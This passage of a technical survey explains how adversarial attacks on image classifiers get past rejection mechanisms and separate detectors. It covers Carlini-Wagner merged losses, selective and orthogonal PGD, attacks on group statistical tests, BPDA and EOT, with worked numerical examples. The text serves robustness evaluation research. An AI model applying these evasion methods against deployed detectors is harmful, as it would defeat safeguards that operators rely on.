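s_y − max s_j, over the real classes j other than y,

within the budget. Each iteration computes one gradient, tries a starting step size and ten successive doublings of it, and keeps whichever gives the lowest objective. The long trial steps help the search jump out of local minima.

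Each of five repetitions attacked 1,000 test images with l2 perturbations, and the defences had a 10% false positive rate. Without an attack, the undefended networks did slightly better than the defended ones because they refused nothing. Small perturbations moved the activations away from the training data, and refusals rose. Larger ones made the activations indistinguishable from those of the wrong class, and the defence failed. Under attack, DNR was slightly more robust than an earlier version that used only the last layer, and both outperformed the undefended networks.

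The objective has a weakness that the results don't show. It falls as the wrong class's score rises further above the true class's, but DNR accepts or refuses a point based only on the higher score. With θ = 0.5, a point where the true class scores −0.9 and a wrong class scores 0.3 has an objective of −1.2, and DNR refuses it. A point with scores of −0.3 and 0.6 has an objective of −0.9, and DNR accepts and misclassifies it. Because the attack minimizes the objective, it selects the first point over the second, even though only the second fools DNR.

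### Flat regions where the attack gets stuck

Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, used the same objective and step-size search, and found that attacks on DNR often got stuck in the reject region because the gradient there was close to zero. This is largely due to the parameter γ, since the slope of the term for a stored example at distance d is 2γd·e^(−γd²). At d = 3, the slope is 0.0007 when γ = 1 and 0.24 when γ = 0.1, more than 300 times as large. They therefore used "gamma smoothing", which computes the gradients on a copy of DNR with a smaller γ. An attack succeeds only if the image also fools the original DNR.

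FADER makes such defences faster. A support vector machine compares each input with every example it has stored, and training determines how many it stores. FADER replaces it with a small network that learns a fixed number of reference points. For the single-layer defence, this cut the number from 736 to 10 on MNIST and by a factor of about 50 on CIFAR-10. For DNR, it cut the number by a factor of about 20 on MNIST and about 28 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack stayed comparable with l2 budgets of up to 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10, so FADER reduces computation but doesn't add robustness.

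Crecchi and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the defence. On MNIST, the accuracy of three of the four detectors rose again at the largest budgets, because the altered images were so far from any training data that the detectors refused them. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't rise as the budget grows, and a curve that does rise is a sign that the attack is failing.

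*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), co-written by four of DNR's designers, later overturned the favourable picture of DNR. It found that the original attack hadn't converged and had got stuck in the reject class. Repairing the attack reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 2%. One of the paper's checks is to run the attack with no limit on the perturbation size. The allowed images then include real pictures of every other class, so an adversarial example must exist, and any failure is due to the search. Another check uses the loss over the last ten iterations. If the best value is still improving by 1% or more of the loss's total range, the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

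Attacks also weaken a similar defence in newer models. *Vision-language* models answer questions about images, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested a gate that uses such a model's internal activations to accept or reject its answer. On clean images, the gate let through between 10% and 53% of wrong answers, depending on the threshold. At every threshold, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell under attack, and in more than half of the settings it fell below the accuracy of a system that accepts every answer.

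### Training a network to lose confidence

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), published in 2019, changes the slope of the confidence directly. Ordinary adversarial training asks for a confident, correct answer everywhere in the training ball and imposes nothing beyond it, so adversarial examples often lie just outside. For K classes and an l-infinity training budget ε, CCAT's target probabilities are instead

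λ · (all probability on the true class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target probability for the true class fall steeply as the perturbation grows. On CIFAR-10, where ε is 0.03, a perturbation of one brightness level lowers that target to 32%. At half of ε it is 10.1%, close to the 10% of a random guess. They hoped that the network's predictions would stay nearly uniform for perturbations larger than ε and under other norms, so that a confidence threshold could be used to reject those attacks too. Half of each training batch is clean, which keeps the network confident on unaltered images.

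An attack on CCAT has to find the few places where confidence in a wrong class remains high. Stutz and colleagues use an untargeted search that maximises the largest wrong-class probability, without a separate run for each class. They add momentum and backtracking. With backtracking, the attack takes a step only if it raises the objective and otherwise reduces the step size, which stops the search from oscillating. One run starts from the original image and ten start from random points, each with up to 1,000 iterations, whereas 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training.

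The table gives the robust error in per cent, using Stutz and colleagues' definition and threshold. Both kinds of network were trained only on l-infinity perturbations, with the budgets shown.

| Test | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| MNIST, l2, ε = 3 | 81.5 | 0.3 |
| SVHN, l-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| SVHN, l2, ε = 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 |
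| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, ε = 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

CCAT has a very large advantage under l2 attacks. It also did better than a CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together, which had an error of 88.5%. However, that network was trained with an l2 budget of 0.5, a quarter of the budget used in the test. CCAT's error on MNIST may be very low because the l2 test budget of 3 is small compared with the perturbations used to train CCAT. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an l2 length of 8.4. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding length is only 1.7, less than the test budget of 2, and the error is much higher.

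All these figures could also be explained by attacks that missed adversarial examples, because a network that gives nearly uniform answers over a large region leaves an attack little gradient to follow. Attacks on CCAT needed more iterations and many more restarts than attacks on adversarial training did. Stutz and colleagues took this as a sign that CCAT is harder to break, but an unfinished search could produce the same pattern.

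Later l-infinity tests support the second reading, at least in part. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images that CCAT accepted, which was 51.7% under ordinary PGD and 34.2% under a multi-target attack. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations unlike those in training, the stronger attack by Chen and colleagues lowered CCAT's robust accuracy with detection from 38.2% to 8.8%. Neither of these stronger attacks used l2, and nobody in this line of work has tested the l2 case as hard, so the l2 errors in the table should count as lower bounds.

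### Correcting the confidence

Another approach keeps the classifier's confidence but corrects it where it is too high. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* starts from the "true confidence", the probability that the network assigns to the true class. When the ordinary confidence is above one half, the true confidence is above one half if the predicted label is right and below one half if it is wrong. The true confidence would therefore be a perfect test for errors on these inputs, but computing it requires the true label.

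In the paper, a small additional network learns to estimate it. This network outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is A times the ordinary confidence. For the cat picture that the classifier labels "dog" at 91%, the true confidence is 7.5%, so the ideal A is 0.08. For a correct label, the ideal A is 1. If A is within ξ/2 of the ideal and the ordinary confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), the rectified confidence is above one half for every right answer and below one half for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.1, the ordinary confidence has to exceed 0.53.

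This guarantee holds only at inputs where A is accurate, and an attacker can search for inputs where it isn't. The paper's adaptive attacks searched for such inputs with five objectives, each a weighted sum of a classifier loss and a rectified-confidence loss. Some objectives lowered the true class's probability, others raised the confidence in a wrong class, and one was run against several target classes. The new method still did better than the older ones against these attacks, which used 500 steps and ten restarts under an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

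Rectified confidence does modestly better than a plain confidence threshold, even when the attacker ignores the detector. On CIFAR-10, with an l2 budget of 0.5 and at most 5% of correctly classified images refused, accuracy on the accepted images was 70.2% with rectified confidence and 69.1% with a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network.

The detector looked much better against AutoAttack, with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 48.6% without refusals and 84.3% on the accepted images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the detector only had to separate altered images from unaltered ones. AutoAttack also does not optimize for higher rectified confidence.

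The paper also measured how much farther an attack on real networks must move an input for it to be accepted. It added a term for the rectified confidence to the Carlini-Wagner attack and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled both the classifier and the rejection mechanism, using nine values of the penalty weight and 1,000 iterations for each. The table compares the l2 lengths of the perturbations for rectified confidence with those for two other rejection methods: SelectiveNet, which learns when to refuse, and energy-based detection, which computes a score from all the logits.

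| Rejection score | CIFAR-10, wrong label | CIFAR-10, wrong and accepted | CIFAR-100, wrong label | CIFAR-100, wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 0.84 | 2.70 | 0.56 | 2.37 |
| Energy-based detection | 0.85 | 2.42 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.87 | 3.28 | 0.61 | 3.21 |

On CIFAR-10, requiring acceptance made the perturbation almost four times as long for rectified confidence and about three times as long for the other two scores. These lengths are only upper bounds. The test for acceptance was also unusually strict, because the score had to exceed its median on the training images, a threshold that would refuse about half of them. A detector set to refuse 5% of clean images would accept many adversarial examples at smaller distances, so the extra distance is probably much smaller in normal use.

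## How does the attack change when a separate detector decides?

A separate detector's score can change independently of the classifier's scores, so raising the classifier's confidence in a wrong class no longer guarantees acceptance. The attacker also has to move the detector's score into the range that it accepts. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested from seven recent papers. They used their own minimum-norm l2 attack, always aimed at a chosen wrong class, and judged each detector by how much it increased the l2 norm of successful perturbations.

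### Merging the classifier and the detector

Gong and colleagues' detector is a second network whose output D is positive for images it flags as adversarial and negative for the rest. Carlini and Wagner combined it with a classifier of N classes into one function with N + 1 scores. The first N are the classifier's logits, and the extra one is

(D + 1) × (the classifier's highest logit).

When the highest logit is positive, the merged classifier rejects the input if D is positive, because the extra score is then the largest, and keeps the original label if D is negative. For the cat picture, with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, D = −0.4 gives an extra score of 3, so the label stays "cat". D = 0.4 gives an extra score of 7, so the classifier rejects the picture.

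The attack can treat this function as an ordinary classifier. If the target is "dog", the attack reduces the gap between dog's score and the highest rival score. At the start, D = −0.4, the highest rival is cat, and the gap is 2, so the attack tries to change the label. Suppose the logits later become 2.5, 5 and 1, and D rises to 0.2. The extra score is then 6, which makes "reject" the highest rival, so the attack tries to lower D until it is negative.

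Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others. If the penalty varied by several orders of magnitude, no single value of the attack's constant C would work well.

The table gives the mean l2 length of the perturbations that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner attacked Grosse's extra class directly and two of the other defences through the merged function. The last two defences needed their own loss functions.

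| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra "reject" class (Grosse) | 2.26 | less than 5% longer |
| Second network that reads the image (Gong) | 2.31 | less than 5% longer |
| Second network that reads inner layers (Metzen) | – | 0.227 |
| Density of activations (Feinman) | 3.81 | fails without an adaptive attack |
| Disagreement under dropout (Feinman) | 3.68 | 1.1 |

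Detectors that were neural networks gave the least protection. The MNIST perturbations of 3.7 or 3.8 are barely visible, and those on CIFAR-10 are not visible. Still, the perturbation of 1.1 for the dropout defence on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the l2 budget of 0.5 that later became customary on that dataset, so a fixed-budget test with the same attack would have made the defence look fairly strong.

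That defence runs the network many times with some of its units randomly switched off, and refuses the image if the answers vary too much. Attacking the merged function failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scale of the loss, because the variation was computed from probabilities instead of logits. They then fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, added up the ordinary attack loss over the resulting networks, and succeeded on 98% of images.

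The other five detectors needed less work:

- **Two tests with principal component analysis (PCA).** PCA rewrites an image as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples used the last patterns more than clean images did. On MNIST, this was because the border pixels of clean digits are nearly always black. An attack restricted to the earlier patterns avoided detection, and on CIFAR-10 there was no difference to detect. Bhagoji and colleagues let the classifier see only the earlier patterns, but the result was easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network.
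- **PCA on inner layers.** Li and colleagues' chain of detectors would have rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images once trained on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack.
- **Blurring.** A 3-by-3 blur removed 80% of the barely successful adversarial examples. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, and attacking the network with that layer included took no longer perturbations than before.
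- **A statistical test on groups of images.** It missed the attack even when the attacker ignored it.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute for Grosse's defence on half of the MNIST training data, attacked the substitute, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a version trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a defence.

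### Adding the detector's score to the loss

A simpler way to combine the two conditions is to add them. If L is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and g is a detector score that is positive for refused images, the attacker minimises

L(x + δ) + λ·g(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

where the weight λ sets the importance of fooling the detector.

Carlini and Wagner used a sum of this kind against Feinman's density detector, which compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the same class and refuses the image if its density is low. The extra term was the negative logarithm of the density, set to zero once the image had a higher density than half of the training images. They first ran the ordinary attack to find an adversarial example, usually one that the detector would catch, and then modified that example to reduce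 the combined loss. Splitting the search this way let them use a different penalty constant in each phase.

Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, measured how large an l2 perturbation is needed to evade a detector that refuses an image if the network's output changes unusually fast around it, judged by the norm of the output's gradient. The detector rejected 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 96% of adversarial examples from PGD (median l2 perturbation 0.31) and all those from the Carlini-Wagner attack (median 0.34). When the Carlini-Wagner attack also penalized the gradient of the loss, it evaded the detector 78% of the time, but the median perturbation rose to 0.81.

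Evading the detector therefore took about 2.4 times the distance of the same attack without the penalty. More than half of these perturbations would exceed the usual limit of 0.5. But the penalty only roughly matched the detector's test, because it used the gradient of the loss while the detector used the gradient of the network's output. It also kept rewarding smaller gradients after the image was below the threshold. An attack with a better-matched penalty might need a distance of less than 0.81.

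### Why one weight can fail

The two-pixel example shows how sensitive the result can be to λ. The classifier's margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2, and the attacker needs it to be negative within ε = 0.5. Now add a detector that refuses the image when

g = −4.8x₁ − 1.4x₂ − 1

is positive. It accepts the original image, where g = −1, but it refuses the point (−0.3, −0.4) that PGD found earlier, where g = 1. The table shows where PGD ends if it minimises the margin plus λ times g.

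| λ | Perturbation | Margin | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.30, −0.40) | −0.50 | 1.00 | wrong label, refused |
| 0.5 | (−0.09, −0.49) | −0.24 | 0.12 | wrong label, refused |
| 0.6 | (−0.02, −0.50) | −0.06 | −0.21 | wrong label, accepted |
| 1 | (0.28, −0.41) | 1.21 | −1.79 | right label, accepted |

The attack succeeds only with weights between about 0.54 and 0.62. With λ = 1, it pushes the detector score far below zero, which doesn't help, and has too little of the budget left to change the label. Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for when an attack keeps improving on a condition it has already met while the other remains unmet.

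An attacker can search for λ, but each value requires a full run of the attack. On a real network, even this search may fail, because the gradients change during a run while λ stays fixed. For example, if a network is very confident in the right label, the gradient of cross-entropy is tiny at the start. A weight that balances the two terms near the decision boundary would then let the detector term dominate the early steps, and the attack might never reach the boundary. Bryniarski and colleagues note that in the worst case no constant weight works, and the attacker would have to adjust it during the run.

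### Selective PGD works on one condition at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their selective attack checks the current label at every step:

- If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, step to lower the classifier loss.
- If it does, step to lower the detector score.

Projection and clipping follow as usual. Because each step uses only one gradient, it doesn't matter if one gradient is a thousand times longer than the other.

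In the two-pixel example with a step size of 0.1, the first five steps reach (−0.3, −0.4), where the label is wrong but the detector refuses the image. The attack then alternates between detector steps, which lower the detector score g but raise the margin, and classifier steps, which restore the wrong label. Each round makes slight progress toward meeting both conditions. Both hold at the fourteenth step, which reaches (−0.05, −0.50) with a margin of −0.14 and a detector score of −0.07.

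The back-and-forth happens because the two gradients point in largely opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. *A Few Large Shifts* found a similar conflict on a real network. It compared the gradient for misclassification with the gradient for lowering one of its detector's two component scores, using 1,000 adversarial examples from PGD. The median cosine was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the examples.

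### Orthogonal PGD leaves the other condition alone

The orthogonal attack chooses between the conditions in the same way, but first removes the part of the step that would affect the other one. Let u be the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower now, and v the gradient of the other. The attack replaces u with

u − (u·v / |v|²) v,

where u·v is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is at right angles to v, so a short step along it leaves the other loss almost unchanged. (Bryniarski and colleagues write the formula with a projection symbol that, read in the usual way, would leave u pointing in its original direction.)

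Take u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.8, 0.6), which have the same cosine of −0.8. Their inner product is −0.8 and |v|² is 1, so the new direction is

(1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).

Its inner product with v is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0. Under an l2 budget, the attack divides the direction by its length, 0.6, and steps along (−0.6, −0.8) to lower the loss. The loss falls 60% as fast as it would along −u. In general, that fraction is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If c is −0.99, the fraction is only 14%, and if the gradients are exactly opposite, it is zero and the attack has no direction to step in.

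The l2 norm suits this update because dividing by the length doesn't change the direction. The sign step that PGD normally uses for l-infinity would turn (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1), whose inner product with v is −0.2, so the step would also affect the other condition.

An attack can also fail because it protects the other condition. In the two-pixel example, the orthogonal attack starts with a detector score of −1 and keeps it there. It moves to (0.14, −0.48), on the edge of the ball, and stops with a margin of 0.5 and the label still correct. It could raise the detector score almost to zero and still evade detection, but its steps never do so. If it starts instead from PGD's result, (−0.3, −0.4), it succeeds in three steps of 0.1. The two phases that Carlini and Wagner used would have provided a good starting point.

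### Four detectors under both attacks

Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors. The Honeypot defence trains hidden weaknesses into the network and flags images whose activations resemble those the weaknesses produce. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with the output of a second classifier, which is given a transformed version of the image. The steganalysis detector applies a technique for finding messages hidden in pictures, which uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

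The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector rejects 5% of clean images (SR@5) and ε is 0.01. The tests used l-infinity budgets, with ImageNet images for the steganalysis detector and CIFAR-10 images for the others.

| Detector | Designers' own tests | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
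| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | – | 98.8 |

At the more usual budget of about 8/255, every attack in the evaluation succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any wrong label. The teams behind the Honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the adversarial examples worked.

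The steganalysis result is less direct than the others. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector, replacing its original classifier with a small neural network and its pixel statistics with a smooth approximation that gives gradients. The rewritten detector processed only one image per second, so they ran just the orthogonal attack.

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) had already reduced the detection rate of the basic version of the Honeypot defence to zero without exceeding the original limits on the perturbation. The defence's designers responded by adding randomness and checking more layers.

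Neither attack is always better. Selective PGD did far better on Dense Layer Analysis, while orthogonal PGD did clearly better on two other detectors at a stricter threshold, which rejected half of all clean images. There, orthogonal PGD succeeded on 93% of images against the Honeypot defence and 77% against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, compared with 51% and 49% for selective PGD. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the result for Dense Layer Analysis. The orthogonal attack may have kept the detector score lower than necessary, as in the two-pixel example. This seems plausible because ε = 0.01 is a tight budget and the gap disappeared at 8/255.

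These experiments show that the four detectors were weak, but not that a weighted sum would have failed against them, because Bryniarski and colleagues report no results for one. *A Few Large Shifts* compares the two methods on its own detector, where the older one, the weighted sum, was the stronger attack. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, orthogonal PGD reduced the system's robust accuracy to 33.7%. A weighted sum reduced it to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on which of three weights it used. The largest weight gave the lowest accuracy, so an even larger one might have lowered it further.

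Recent papers still use both approaches. *GraphRectify* (2026) tests its detectors with four attacks that each minimise a combined classifier and detector loss, and *GeoDetect* (2026) includes selective gradient descent among its tests. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, since it is only one way to avoid waste and may be wrong for a future defence. An evaluator can easily run all three methods and keep any successful adversarial example.

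### Detectors that judge groups of images

Some detectors examine a group of images and decide whether the group as a whole looks clean. This makes small differences easier to see. If an attack shifts some measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation, the change is almost undetectable in one image. But the average over 1,000 images shifts by about three times its standard error, a shift that is easy to detect.

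The usual tool is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar images are within each of two groups with how similar they are between the groups. To decide whether a value is unusually high, the detector pools the images, splits them randomly into two groups many times, and recalculates the MMD for each split. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

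The test that Carlini and Wagner examined failed to detect their attack even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) blamed the way earlier researchers had applied the test. They had used an untuned measure of similarity that was too crude for images, and their shuffling assumed that adversarial examples were independent of one another. Gao, Liu and colleagues' version, SAMMD, compares activations from the classifier instead of pixels, tunes the comparison, and allows for dependence. It detected ordinary attacks reliably. In later tests on CIFAR-10, it needed only 30 adversarial examples to detect an l-infinity PGD attack every time, and 40 to do the same for the l2 attack DDN.

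Those tests come from Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, who then evaded SAMMD. They altered 250 images at once and minimised

γ · MMD(clean images, altered images) + the sum of the classifier losses.

The MMD term pulls the whole group towards the distribution of clean images, and the weight γ plays the same role as λ. An attack on the activations that SAMMD examines cut SAMMD's detection rate with 100 images to 1%, but the group was still detectable in most earlier layers. Kaya and colleagues therefore summed the MMD over all layers. Tests with 100 images then detected the group at most 3% of the time at any layer, and the classifier still gave 97% of the altered images the intended wrong label.

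Raising γ made the attack harder to detect, but fewer images reached their target class. With γ = 1, every image reached its target, but SAMMD detected groups of 300 images in 20% of tests. With γ = 32, 97% of the images reached their target and the detection rate fell to 6%. With γ = 128, the detection rate was almost zero, but only 58% of the images reached their target.

Images that each look normal can still stand out as a group. Kaya and colleagues also tried an older attack that moves each image's activations towards those of one randomly chosen clean image. These images can pass detectors that look at them individually, but tests on groups of 100 caught them more than 60% of the time at most layers. Images that blended in as a group, however, also got past individual detectors. To catch 95% of them, Feinman's density detector would have had to reject 95% of clean images, which is no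 better than guessing. To catch the same share of ordinary PGD images, it would have had to reject 40% of clean images.

A defender could also switch to a different statistical test. The attack was designed for the MMD, but when Kaya and colleagues trained a new classifier to tell the altered images from clean ones, the classifier's test still detected the altered images at most 6% of the time. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) minimised the criteria of several tests together, so that the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender uses.

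Larger groups do help the defender. SAMMD detected the attack 78% of the time when it had 1,000 images to tune its comparison and another 1,000 to test. But a defender may never see that many adversarial examples together, and many may have already caused harm by the time enough have accumulated.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tried to build a detector that needs only small groups. It combines measurements of how widely the activations spread and how they respond to random noise. The table gives its detection rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The adaptive attack minimised the detector's statistic while raising the classifier's loss.

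| Measurement | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread alone | PGD | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spread alone | adaptive | 18.6 | 32.6 | 61.4 |
| Response to noise alone | PGD | 48.6 | 82.8 | 100 |
| Response to noise alone | adaptive | 38.8 | 71.4 | 91.4 |
| Both | PGD | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | adaptive | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 |

The spread works better than the response to noise against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but worse against an adaptive attacker, who can easily suppress it. Changing the response to noise while keeping the wrong label seems to be harder. The groups in the table contained only adversarial examples. When 40 of the 50 examples in a group were clean, the combined detector caught ordinary PGD only 35% of the time.

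The combined result under adaptive attack is the best of any group detector here. However, the detector's own designers ran the attack, with about half the budget that Kaya and colleagues allowed. Gao and colleagues had also reported that SAMMD withstood an adaptive attack, but Kaya and colleagues later found a stronger one.

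## What can an attacker do when the gradients are missing or misleading?

Attacks on separate detectors usually follow the gradient of the detector's score, but some detectors have no gradient or a misleading one. Gradient masking occurs when a defence stops gradient attacks this way even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. The paper examines nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held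 up.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

Hard thresholds and counts produce ranges of input over which the output doesn't change. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros before classification. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the gradient between them is zero.

Nearest-neighbour lookups produce a gradient that misleads. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), also among the seven, compares the distances from an image's activations to those of its nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images. The gradient treats the current neighbours as fixed, but others take their place as the image moves. An attack by LID's own designers, which added the detector's score to the loss, never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and simply made the classifier's mistakes more confident.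 With an l-infinity budget of 0.015, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial examples, compared with 98% of clean images. (The designers had said that they didn't intend LID as a defence.)

Randomness makes the gradient change from one run to the next. When scores saturate, the gradient can round to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in classifiers trained on voting data, which often gave one of their two classes a confidence of exactly 1, and restored the gradients with a modified DLR loss. The kernels in Deep Neural Rejection are flat far from the stored examples, so Crecchi and colleagues computed gradients on a smoother copy.

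Sometimes the attacker only has to fix a numerical problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence whose code applied a sigmoid to each network's output and then took logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed those operations and used the margin loss, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting every class, with restarts, reduced it to below 5%.

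### A step and a smooth stand-in

Suppose a detector refuses any image with three or more values above 0.5. It would refuse an image with the values 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.2. Lowering one of the 0.52s to 0.5 would get the image accepted, but the gradient of the number of values above 0.5 is zero.

The attacker can replace each hard step with the curve

s(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(v − 0.5))).

At 0.52, the curve's height is 0.60 and its slope is 4.8, while at 0.2 the slope is only 0.05. An l2 step of length 0.05 against this gradient lowers each of the first three values to about 0.491 and barely changes the fourth. The real count drops to 0, and the detector accepts the image.

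A steeper curve follows the step more closely but is flatter away from the threshold. If the attacker replaces 20 with 200, the slope at 0.6 falls from 2.1 to 0.0000004, so values only slightly away from the threshold again give no usable gradient.

### Replace the step on the backward pass only

The smooth count for the original image is 1.8, so an attacker who used the curve for everything would conclude that the detector already accepted the image, and would stop. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, avoids this error by running the real defence on the forward pass, which gives the true count of 3, and using the smooth curve only to compute the gradient. Any later layers also receive their real inputs, so their part of the gradient is correct. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack was many times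 less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

Thermometer encoding had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combined defence did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the designers had trained it on examples from their weaker attack.

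If a defence cleans up the image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it, the simplest stand-in for the cleaning step's gradient is that of the identity function. The attacker runs the cleaning step, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original input. This is reasonable when cleaning changes the image only slightly. BPDA gradients are inexact, so the attack often needs more iterations. The attacker can check them by comparing the predicted slope with the actual change in the loss after a small step, as *DRIFT* (2025) does in random directions.

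BPDA doesn't work on every function. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that counts how many attack steps it takes to change an image's label. The detector's designers had attacked it, with limited success, by applying BPDA to a loss with four terms, two of which imitated that test. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that BPDA works only if the loss is already almost differentiable.

A stand-in gradient can also work worse than the true one. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image before classification. One collapsed under BPDA, but models that reconstructed more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using the true gradients were usually the best or a close second against those more realistic models. BPDA sometimes did better at the large l-infinity budget of 16/255, so it is worth trying both.

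Other defences do have a gradient, but it passes through so many operations that it vanishes or explodes. Defense-GAN, for example, runs gradient descent to replace an MNIST image with a similar one from an image generator G, and classifies the replacement. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's input z instead of the pixels, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + C · loss(G(z)).

This attack always found an adversarial example that the generator could produce, with perturbations 46% longer than those for the undefended classifier. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged, but the real version altered them enough to stop the attack. An attack using BPDA still left the classifier with 55% accuracy, so this was the one defence the attacks broke only partially.

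### Average over the randomness

Against a randomised defence, the attacker wants an image that fools it on most runs. Expectation over transformation (EOT) samples the defence's random choices several times at each step and follows the average gradient. If the samples are independent, averaging n gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √n.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at an l-infinity budget of 0.031 by averaging the gradient over ten random samples at each step. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in ten out of ten trials.

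The attacker has to average the gradients during the search. Restarting an attack many times, or averaging the perturbations from several failed attacks, doesn't help much if each run follows noisy gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tested gradient averaging on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, and averaging its gradients over 40 random deletions reduced accuracy to 15%.

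EOT works only if each sampled gradient is informative. Suppose the earlier detector added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each value before applying its threshold. A value of 0.52 would then count as bright 66% of the time, and a value of 0.51 would count as bright 58% of the time, so the average count would have a clear slope. But every sampled gradient would still be zero, and so would their average. The attacker would have to estimate the slope from the scores or combine EOT with BPDA.

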